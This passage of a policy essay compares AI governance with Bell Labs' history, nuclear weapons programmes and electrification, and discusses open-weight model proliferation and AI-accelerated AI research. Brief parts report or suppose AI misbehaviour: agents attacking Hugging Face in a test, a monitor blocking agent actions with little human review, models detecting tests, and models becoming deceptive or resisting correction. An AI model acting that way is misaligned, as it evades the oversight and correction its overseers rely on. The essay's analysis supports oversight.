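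Hinton raised a harder problem in a May 2023 interview with Reuters when he said that it was not at all clear what to do about AI. With climate change, he said, "it's very easy to recommend what you should do: you just stop burning carbon." A country that replaces its coal plants with solar panels has solved its part of the problem and still has electricity. If it stopped training more capable AI models, it would only postpone its part of the AI problem, and it would give up the benefits of new models for as long as it waited. Stopping is just as easy to recommend for AI, and would be easier to carry out, since heating, transport and farming depend on fossil fuels, while nobody yet depends on a model that doesn't exist. But the Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because chemists found other ways to run a refrigerator, and AI researchers have not yet found a way to build very capable systems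 that they know to be safe.

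## Lessons drawn from Bell Labs and industrial research

Finding a safe way to build very capable AI is a research problem, and Bell Labs is the usual example of a company that was good at research. Its scientists worked for AT&T, a telephone monopoly, and they invented the transistor and the solar cell and won at least nine Nobel Prizes. Some people conclude that companies sheltered from competition do the best research. Others point out that AT&T suppressed inventions that threatened its business, or that the government made it share its patents in return for not breaking it up.

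People who write about AI tend to use parts of this history rather than the laboratory as a whole. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) credits the patent settlement with helping to open the way for the internet, and calls for early rules to keep AI open too. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, compares today's AI companies to the telecoms and computing firms that would have preferred a closed internet. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, defend a little market power in AI, but they argue from growth theory. Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* does not discuss AI. The comparison therefore relies mostly on economists' studies of AT&T and on general commentary about innovation, and none of these writers has developed it as thoroughly as scholars have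 developed the comparison with nuclear technology.

### Who paid for Bell Labs

In the mid-1950s AT&T owned or controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, which relied on research from Bell Labs. Together these companies formed the Bell System.

Regulators let AT&T charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return on its equipment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a telephone company has running costs of $900 million and equipment worth $1 billion, and that regulators allow an 8% return. It can collect $980 million from its customers. If it spends another $20 million on research and regulators accept the expense, it can collect $1 billion, so its shareholders lose nothing. A company with competitors can't simply raise its prices to cover its research.

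Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) report in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that Bell Labs had 6,000 employees in 1950. A third of them were professional scientists and engineers, about 1% of all those in the United States. When AT&T founded the laboratory in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with telephones, so its first head of research wanted to cover everything from metallurgy and optics to physiology and psychology. The Bell System was so large that some part of it could probably use whatever the laboratory discovered. Even so, a government investigation in 1934 found that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of them.

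According to Hackaday, Bell Labs researchers could easily spend a few years on whatever interested them, with only mild pressure to choose something useful to the company. The scientists people remember had this freedom, but most of the staff did ordinary development work for the telephone system.

### The transistor and the $25,000 licence

The transistor grew out of AT&T's need for a better way to amplify telephone calls. Its vacuum tubes were bulky, used a lot of power and burned out. After the Second World War, Bell Labs put physicists, a chemist and a circuit engineer in one group to study semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity better than glass but worse than copper.

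William Shockley, one of the group's leaders, designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a semiconductor, but it didn't work. John Bardeen, a theorist, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. He and Walter Brattain, an experimenter, investigated the surface and in December 1947 got a piece of germanium to amplify a signal through two closely spaced gold contacts. Shockley then worked out a sturdier design. It needed very pure crystals, which Gordon Teal, a chemist, had started growing with little support from his managers.

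AT&T shared the transistor with other companies, though it could have kept the technology to itself. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes the nine-day course that AT&T held in April 1952 for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies. Over 30 companies then paid a $25,000 advance on royalties for a licence. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors on the course. Sony, then a struggling young company, bought a licence in 1953 and went on to sell more than 1.5 million pocket radios.

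AT&T was generous partly because the government was suing to break it up, and high prices for transistors would have drawn attention to its power. Some of its engineers also expected to learn from other companies' improvements. Nagler and colleagues compared citations of the transistor patents with citations of similar patents from other companies, and found that citations of the transistor patents jumped once licensing began. A later cut in royalties had no further effect. Companies that attended the course had an especially large increase in follow-on work relative to their usual patenting, but most of the extra inventions came from people who had not attended.

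So access and teaching mattered more than the exact price. This probably applies to AI too, where a paper may leave out much of the practical knowledge needed to train a model. It also means a company can publish a lot without helping competitors much.

### The answering machine in Hickman's office

By early 1935 Clarence Hickman, an engineer at Bell Labs, had a machine about six feet tall in his office that answered his telephone and recorded messages on magnetic tape. AT&T soon ordered the laboratory to stop all research on magnetic recording. Communications of the ACM recounts how the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company archive in the 1990s, along with memos explaining the decision. Managers feared that customers would stop using the telephone if someone might record them. They expected businessmen to worry that a recording could undo a written contract, and they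 thought that perhaps two-thirds of calls were obscene, indecent or ethically dubious.

Economists have a more general explanation, the *replacement effect*. Suppose an established company earns $100 million a year from its old product and would earn $120 million from a new one that replaces it. The invention is worth $20 million a year to that company but up to $120 million to a newcomer. If developing it costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the newcomer has a reason to go ahead.

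AT&T delayed magnetic recording in America but did not stop it. A Danish engineer had patented a magnetic recorder in 1898, and German companies developed good tape machines in the 1930s. Americans copied these machines after the war. Communications of the ACM also lists mobile phones among the technologies that AT&T suppressed or failed to market. The mobile phone example is less clear, because the Federal Communications Commission took many years to set aside enough radio frequencies.

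A frontier AI company would have trouble hiding a new ability for long, since several rivals are looking for the same things. Evidence that AI is dangerous would be easier to hide. If a company finds that a standard training method makes models deceptive, for example, its rivals may have found the same thing and have the same commercial reason to say nothing. Competition would lead to disclosure only if someone could profit from it.

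### What the government got in 1956

In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department sided with AT&T because it relied on Bell Labs, and helped get the case frozen during the Korean War. After Eisenhower became president, his Attorney General asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T sent a list in 1954, and the consent decree of January 1956 largely followed it.

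AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license all of its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked, and later ones at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. A congressional committee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

Watzinger and colleagues estimated how the free patents affected later invention. To approximate what would have happened without the decree, they compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other companies. Each comparison patent matched a Bell patent in year, technical field and number of citations up to 1949. The researchers then counted how often later patents from companies other than Bell cited each group. A patent that builds on an earlier one has to cite it even if the licence is free, so citations give a rough measure of follow-on invention.

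Bell's patents and the comparison patents received almost the same number of citations until 1954 and then diverged. Between 1955 and 1960, every 100 Bell patents received about 13.5 citations a year, 17% more than the roughly 11.5 expected from the comparison patents. Citations from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for large, old companies. The increase began a year before the decree, but AT&T had already offered to license its patents by then. The transistor patents don't account for the increase.

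The increase came almost entirely from outside telecommunications. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion in the final version of the study, published in the *American Economic Journal*, and describe the overall effect as lasting. Telephone makers could now copy Bell's designs for free, but they had no buyers because AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

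The decree worked well as a bargain for industries AT&T wasn't in, but failed in the industry the lawsuit was about. It was also less deliberate than "bargain" suggests, because the government had wanted to break up the company and settled for patents when it couldn't.

A similar patent-licensing decree would do much less in AI, because AI companies keep their most valuable knowledge secret instead of patenting it. The government would have to make them share training methods or model weights, which would be dangerous if the models are dangerous. It could still demand safety research, test results and access for outside researchers. In return, it could offer protection from antitrust law, which companies need if they want to slow down together.

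AT&T's refusal to connect rival telephones has a closer modern counterpart in a 2026 Anthropic policy that Konwinski describes. The policy could silently worsen the company's AI product when a customer seemed to be using it to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers objected. A decree that opened AI research but let companies hinder competitors this way would repeat the weakness of the 1956 decree.

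### Did research suffer when AT&T broke up?

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the suit led to the company's break-up. From January 1984 the local telephone companies were independent and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric supplied 92% of their equipment in 1982 but 58% by 1986.

Many people feared for Bell Labs, which stayed with AT&T but lost the local monopolies that had supported it. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) compared technologies in which Bell was active with similar ones in which it was not. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 1,065 more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, an increase of 19% (margin of error 7% to 31%). The patents also covered a wider variety of technical approaches.

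Bell's own patents fell by about 107 a year, or 24%, but the number of its most-cited patents didn't fall. In a summary for the website ProMarket, Schnitzer and Watzinger conclude that the years before the break-up were a time of "missing innovations". They would apply the lesson to today's large technology companies only where a company controls something essential to its competitors, as AT&T controlled the local lines.

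The study is good evidence that the monopoly was holding back telephone technology, but weaker evidence about the kind of science that made Bell Labs famous. Claude Shannon's theory of information, for example, was published as a paper, which a count of patents would miss. The estimates also end in 1990, while the laboratory declined over a longer period. AT&T spun off most of it in 1996, and its owner at the time stopped basic physics research there in 2008.

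Hackaday blames the break-up for this decline, but corporate science was shrinking in other industries too. In *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi found that large American companies moved away from scientific research between 1980 and 2007. Their scientists published less in a range of industries, and investors came to value a company's scientific research less, while its patents kept their value. The change seems to go with globalisation and with companies concentrating on fewer businesses, which leaves them with less use for unexpected discoveries. It does not seem to reflect science becoming less useful.

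On that reasoning, AI companies should want to do basic research, because a better training method can improve a product that lawyers, programmers and chemists all use. The fact that AI is a general-purpose technology weakens several other comparisons but strengthens this one.

### A monopoly that lasts six months

Goldstein and Salib say that innovation is greatest in a "sweet spot", where companies face enough competition that they have to keep working but can still profit from what they invent. They think AI may be close to it. About four companies compete at the frontier, and a model as good as today's best becomes cheap to train about six months later, so a leading company can earn high profits for a while before it has to invent something else. Even if AI became a natural monopoly, in which one company could serve everyone more cheaply than two could, they would advise doing nothing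 about it for now.

This is a reasonable argument against regulating AI companies like the old telephone monopoly. It doesn't support building another Bell Labs, because the companies are protected from competition for far too short a time. Six months of high profits can fund the next model, but not a physicist's ten-year study of the surface of a crystal. Goldstein and Salib discuss the dangers of AI separately from market power, and favour regulating those dangers.

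Google is the closest thing AI has had to the old AT&T. Advertising paid for a large research group with considerable freedom, and in 2017 eight of its researchers published the *transformer*, the network design used in nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT while Google was still keeping its own chatbot from the public. AT&T had risked little by licensing the transistor, because its local telephone companies kept buying their equipment from Western Electric. Google, however, gave a competitor the means to attack its main product when it published the transformer. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had started to delay or withhold research that might help rivals.

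### Running a weapons laboratory without profit

AT&T also worked directly for the government. In 1949 President Truman asked it to run Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, such as fuses and safety locks. The request came four months after the government had sued to break up the company. AT&T's president agreed, but pointed out that the government was suing to destroy the organisation it now wanted to use.

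AT&T ran Sandia until 1993. The government decided what it needed, owned the laboratory and paid the costs, while the company supplied managers and methods without taking a profit or a fee. AT&T did benefit in another way, because the Defense Department's goodwill helped it keep Western Electric in 1956.

The arrangement is an attractive model for AI because it combines a private company's skill with public control over how that skill is used. But AT&T had no bomb business of its own, whereas an AI company that ran a government AI laboratory would learn things it could use in its own products, and might steer the work towards them. AT&T also had a secure income and could spare good managers, while AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. The model would suit work with little commercial value, such as testing whether containment holds or protecting weights from foreign spies,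 better than building the most capable system.

### AI companies, neolabs and Bell Labs compared

| | Bell Labs around 1950 | Frontier AI companies in 2026 | Neolabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Telephone customers, at regulated prices | Customers, investors and, at Google, advertising | Mainly investors |
| Rivals | Few in telephones | Several, often only months behind | One another and the big companies |
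| Publication | Much of its science, and patents | Many scientific results, few details of training | Slightly more than half have published code |
| Time horizon | A decade or more for some projects | Often months between models | As long as investors will wait |
| Public duty | Regulated service and military work | Voluntary promises and some new laws | Mostly what the founders promise |

*Neolabs* are independent AI laboratories, often founded by well-known researchers who have left the big companies. Some put research ahead of early sales. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 neolabs founded in two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. The best known, Safe Superintelligence, was founded by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. It has reportedly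 raised $8 billion and says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

Neolabs seem to be trying to get the long time horizon of Bell Labs without its monopoly. This could work for a few years, but investors, unlike telephone customers, can refuse to put in more money. Neolabs also lack a parent company. Physicists at Bell Labs knew which problems were worth solving because those problems kept arising in the telephone system, and Western Electric could manufacture the solutions. A neolab with an unexpected result has to build a business around it or let someone else do so.

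The big AI companies have begun doing a good deal of science outside AI. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that Google DeepMind's work has been on the cover of *Nature* nine times, and that OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in one day. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, is developing 17 possible medicines.

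The article suggests that AI companies pursue discovery mainly to improve their models, though they say they care about it for its own sake, and many of their researchers probably do. Unsolved mathematical problems make good training material because a computer can check a proof. AT&T also paid for science because it expected to use the results, so a selfish motive is no reason to object to the research. But the motive does affect which problems get attention. AT&T's scientists studied crystals and noise on the line because of the problems the company faced, while training models this way leads AI companies to questions whose answers a machine can check.

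### Would the model work for safety research?

AT&T was very good at making things that didn't break, which is one kind of safety. It owned the network and the telephones in people's homes, so it paid for every repair. In 1924 one of its engineers, Walter Shewhart, invented the control chart, a graph that factories still use to tell a real fault from ordinary variation. For the first transatlantic telephone cable, in 1956, Bell engineers had to build amplifiers that could run on the sea floor for 20 years. They used an old type of vacuum tube instead of their own new transistor because they knew how long the tube lasted. The cable stayed in service until 1978.

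AI companies have a similar reason to prevent failures that annoy their customers, but less reason to prevent a disaster whose victims are mostly other people. Without something like Trout's compulsory insurance, a sheltered AI laboratory would probably do excellent work on reliability and too little on preventing catastrophes.

Safety research also seldom has answers that a computer can check. For example, nobody has a proof that a model will behave well in situations it wasn't trained on. The training method that makes mathematics attractive to AI companies relies on checkable answers, so it gives them little reason to work on safety. Safety research therefore needs patient, long-term funding like that of Bell Labs, but preferably from someone who doesn't sell the model. A company that does might suppress a discovery that threatened its main product, as AT&T did with Bell Labs' work on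 magnetic tape.

Konwinski wants a "research commons" in which universities, companies and the state share enough computing power to work near the frontier. He argues that safety comes from many people finding one another's mistakes, as in medicine and aviation, but admits that the commons would not match the big companies' budgets. Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government laboratory could win an all-out race, but would support one with a specific goal that the market is unlikely to pursue. Safety research fits that description, and a laboratory devoted to it wouldn't need to win the race. It would need access to the companies' best models, and it would have to keep results secret if they also showed how to make a model more dangerous.

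Even a well-run public laboratory can wait years for anyone to act on its results. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president of Sandia, warned the Atomic Energy Commission that some older bombs carried on aircraft might explode in a crash or a fire. Sandia's engineers had already designed better safety devices, but the military was reluctant to spend money on old weapons, and the improvements took well over a decade.

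## The argument that AI is unlike all three

Two groups of critics think these histories are poor guides to AI, for nearly opposite reasons. One group considers AI an ordinary technology, closer to electricity than to a bomb, that will spread slowly and that governments can regulate one use at a time. The other considers it more dangerous than anything in the three histories, because AI systems may come to make their own plans, improve themselves and resist correction.

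### Too ordinary or too dangerous

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American security scholars, take the first view in AI Frontiers. They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, but governments couldn't withhold any ingredient of AI as reliably, because smugglers move chips and better methods reduce the need for them. A single crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They would rather build on existing bodies that set rules for particular uses, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

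Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the fullest version of this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In Narayanan's slides on the essay, large language models are an invention and an AI code editor is an innovation. Diffusion is the process by which people adopt such products and adapt their work to them. It has its own speed, so a model can pass a medical exam long before hospitals trust it with patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety-critical uses to lag decades behind what the models can do.

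They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in an outline that the blogger Jonathan Stephens quotes. The main defence they propose against catastrophe is resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, points out that the argument against regulation doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

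Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that superintelligence would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. The website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), lists ten reasons on a page titled *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* Bombs aren't smarter than people and don't copy themselves, improve themselves or make plans, and engineers can calculate roughly how powerful one will be before they build it. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and people can learn from a reactor explosion, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence.

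Three of the ten contrasts concern people rather than machines: investors don't fund private stockpiles of bombs, experts agree that bombs kill, and world leaders treat nuclear war as unacceptable. The leaders' attitude took time to form. In 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Governments could also come to fear AI, so this contrast may not last.

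The other contrasts concern the technology itself, and most of them are real, so each needs checking against the lessons it might rule out.

### A technology with many uses

AI has a much wider range of uses than the bomb, but that hardly sets it apart from fossil fuels or Bell Labs' transistor. Nearly every industry burns fossil fuels, and the transistor ended up in almost everything. Even nuclear technology has civilian uses besides power stations, such as treating cancer and sterilising medical equipment. Afina and Lewis note that the IAEA's statute charges it with promoting nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity. The agency polices a small, dangerous part of the technology while encouraging most of it.

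AI's breadth of use counts against any plan that requires most countries to go without AI, but is a weaker objection to rules that cover only frontier training, because very few users of AI train frontier models.

Regulating each use, as Horowitz and Kahn prefer, suits harms that an existing regulator understands. A banking regulator can check whether an AI system refuses loans unfairly, much as it would check a loan officer. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so there was no customer use to regulate. Regulators of medicines or aircraft also don't cover a person who asks a chatbot about nerve agents. The FDA is an odd model for this position too, because it makes a company show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, which is close to how the NRC treats a reactor.

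AI is spreading unevenly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index found that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for the country's working-age population, and people in Nigeria only 0.2 times as much. Even inside Anthropic, AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Slow adoption gives hospitals and employers time to adjust, but it offers much less protection against hackers, who can start using a new model on the day it appears.

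### Copies that cost almost nothing

Horowitz and Kahn make a stronger point when they say that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear programmes depend on scarce materials. The research group Epoch AI estimated how quickly open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best models. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the best model then available, open or closed, was not clearly ahead of it. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher.

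Open models may be further behind than public benchmarks show. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as long on private benchmarks. In hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

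These figures mostly measure how fast other developers catch up. Once they do, models can spread further by being copied. AISI describes the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights as persistent and irreversible.

Like Kennedy, McNamara expected nuclear weapons to spread widely. According to Asterisk's *The puzzle of non-proliferation*, he thought that eight more countries, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, might have them by 1973, and that the cost might then fall by a factor of two to five. Only two of the eight, China and Israel, had the bomb by 1973. Confident forecasts that nobody can contain a technology therefore deserve some suspicion. But even at the lower price, every new nuclear power would have needed its own reactors or enrichment plants, which other governments could look for and obstruct, whereas someone who downloads an AI model needs no such facilities.

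So non-proliferation fails for published models, but delay can still help. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. They will have to be quick. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

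Szilard's main point in 1939 was that scientists should decide what to withhold before anyone publishes. The argument is stronger for model weights than it was for neutron counts, because a published model works as soon as someone runs it.

### Private companies that sell to everyone

Private companies also helped make the atomic bomb. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. None owned what they made. A 1946 act reserved fissile material for the government, and Congress didn't allow private ownership until 1964. Private control of frontier AI is therefore partly a legal choice. Congress could choose differently, though taking over an existing industry would be much harder than keeping a new one under public ownership.

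The bigger difference is that AI companies have customers. Missile treaties let governments count weapons that only they owned and wanted to keep from everyone else. That approach doesn't suit a product whose makers earn more with every new user. Reactor licensing and climate policy are better precedents because both set rules for private companies that sell something the public wants.

Mass release also exposes a gap in current American policy. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the framework doesn't cover open models, whose release nobody can undo.

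### Systems that act on their own

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that none of the technologies in the three histories makes plans. A warhead doesn't move itself, for example, and a coal plant doesn't look for ways around its permit. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. It made more than a billion decisions that month, so it must have blocked over 21,000 actions. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passed about 50 of them to people. Many of the blocked actions may have been harmless mistakes, but people can look at only a tiny sample.

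AI's autonomy undermines the lessons from deterrence more than any others. A threat works on a government that understands it and has something to lose. Nobody knows whether an AI agent would respond to a threat, or what kind of threat would work. The law can still deter the company that runs the agent, if the company has to pay for the damage the agent causes.

Other nuclear practices apply better to AI if one compares the agent with a launch officer rather than a missile. American rules require at least two authorised people to be present when anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. An AI company could likewise require a second approval before an agent publishes code or moves model weights. The rule only works if the two are unlikely to fail together, so a copy of the same model would be a poor choice for the second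 approver.

### AI systems that do AI research

Engineers have long used machines to make better machines. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and chip designers rely on computers. AI differs because people can hand over more of the thinking to it.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much its own model, Claude, contributes to its AI research and development. Raj explains the scale in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", an AI system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude's share of the work at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None had reached AL5.

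The index measures who does the work, but a company can automate a lot of research without improving its models any faster. Until November, outsiders had little evidence of a large speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi is sure that progress is accelerating, but concedes that one could argue from released models alone that it jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

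METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, changed the picture on 5 November with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report how much the estimates vary:

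| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |

Most of the benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, and METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A doubling is therefore the best estimate for one company over one year. It is too early to call the doubling sustained, and nobody has shown that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

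Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls. On average, they guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers this very weak evidence, but even an accurate figure would be compatible with a doubling overall. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5 of the original time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

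People most want to know whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Despite his ten contrasts, Yudkowsky has compared this possibility to a uranium pile, the earliest kind of nuclear reactor, which goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as physicists add fuel. Grace (2015) explains the comparison in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*. Each splitting nucleus causes on average *k* further splits. If *k* is 0.99, every chain eventually dies out, but if it is 1.01, the reaction is about 21,000 times as strong after 1,000 rounds.

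For AI, *k* would be the amount of further progress that each unit of progress causes. In this simple picture, a doubling doesn't mean *k* has passed 1. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. A July 2026 note by METR researchers, on a paper they wrote with seven economists, lists reasons why an acceleration might not last, such as shortages of data, computing power or experiments. The researchers find none of these reasons overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

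The time each round takes matters as much as *k*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time per round would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months. But if training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year, though growth could still be dangerously fast.

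*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* also gives reason for doubt, arguing that an AI system unsure whether its successor would share its goals would have the same grounds for caution as people do. This argument may apply to a future system that decides for itself what to build, but Anthropic's current acceleration comes mainly from researchers using AI as an assistant, who have no such hesitation.

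Lessons about timing are less reliable for AI because AI systems can do AI research, and the pace of progress can then double in a year. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol over more than a decade. Neither period is a safe guide to how long a lead in AI will last or how long negotiators will have to reach an agreement.

The uranium pile does offer a different lesson for AI, which is the value of measuring how close a threshold is. As Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons at each stage and predicted almost exactly which layer would bring *k* to 1. AI companies have no comparable measurement. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that outsiders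 depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

METR's work is the closest thing to a measurement, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that publishing it would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That fear is reasonable, but secrecy limits outside review, as it did in 1942, when no outsider checked the calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. METR has at least shown that it will disagree with Anthropic, since in May it judged that an earlier company report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion.

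### Systems nobody fully understands

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that AI could in principle be easier to control than a reactor, because people who fully understood an AI system could choose how it works, whereas nobody can choose the physics of uranium. But they say nobody is anywhere near that level of understanding. According to Raj, Anthropic itself says that AI's growing role in research could make systems harder for people to understand.

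Early nuclear engineers understood less than this contrast suggests. Castle Bravo surprised them, and so did Hanford. The first large reactor there started up in September 1944, ran for some hours and then shut down because of reactor poisoning. DuPont's engineers had insisted on about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and loading those overcame the problem. AI developers can also leave a margin for the unknown, for example by giving a model far less access than tests suggest is safe. But they don't know how large the margin should be, whereas the physicists at Hanford could soon calculate how much extra uranium they needed.

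Medicine is a closer precedent than any of the three histories. Doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it works, and the FDA can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown if trials show that it is safe and effective. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may be able to detect that it is being tested, so trials are weaker evidence for AI than for drugs. Not knowing how a model works also rules out risk calculations like the Rasmussen study's, but it doesn't weaken the case for making the developer carry the burden of proof or pay for accidents.

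### Electricity and other replacements

Many people who reject the nuclear comparison replace it with another. O'Reilly, in a piece that welcomes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, likens the belief that AI is unprecedented to a map that could be wrong. The belief that AI resembles electricity could be wrong too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That point is about the essay's readers, and the electricity comparison should still be tested in the same way as the others.

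Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1900, and only about half by 1920. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts, so replacing the engine with a big electric motor gained the owner little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged or rebuilt the factory to suit. Electric power spread slowly because owners had to reorganise before they saw much benefit.

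That condition holds for a hospital or a bank, so the electricity comparison is probably a good guide to how fast AI will change most jobs. It doesn't hold for a criminal with a downloaded model, or for the AI companies themselves, where Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor's lesson is therefore sound for the economy but weak for the dangers that led people to compare AI with the bomb.

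The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests learning from cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, and concentrating on norms of responsible behaviour. Microbes can copy themselves, which is an important similarity between biological weapons and AI. But the 1972 convention banning these weapons included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme after joining. This precedent supports verification more than it supports relying on norms.

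*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford, compares AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. The comparison may give people a better picture of indirect harm, but no government has ever had to manage a nuclear winter, so there is no record of which measures work.

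People who prefer to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution have a long record to draw on, but it doesn't support leaving a new technology unregulated. Britain passed laws in 1802 and 1819 to limit children's work in cotton mills, but relied on local magistrates to enforce them, and mill owners widely ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833 created four paid inspectors with the power to enter the mills.

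## Whether a disaster must come first, and whether there is time

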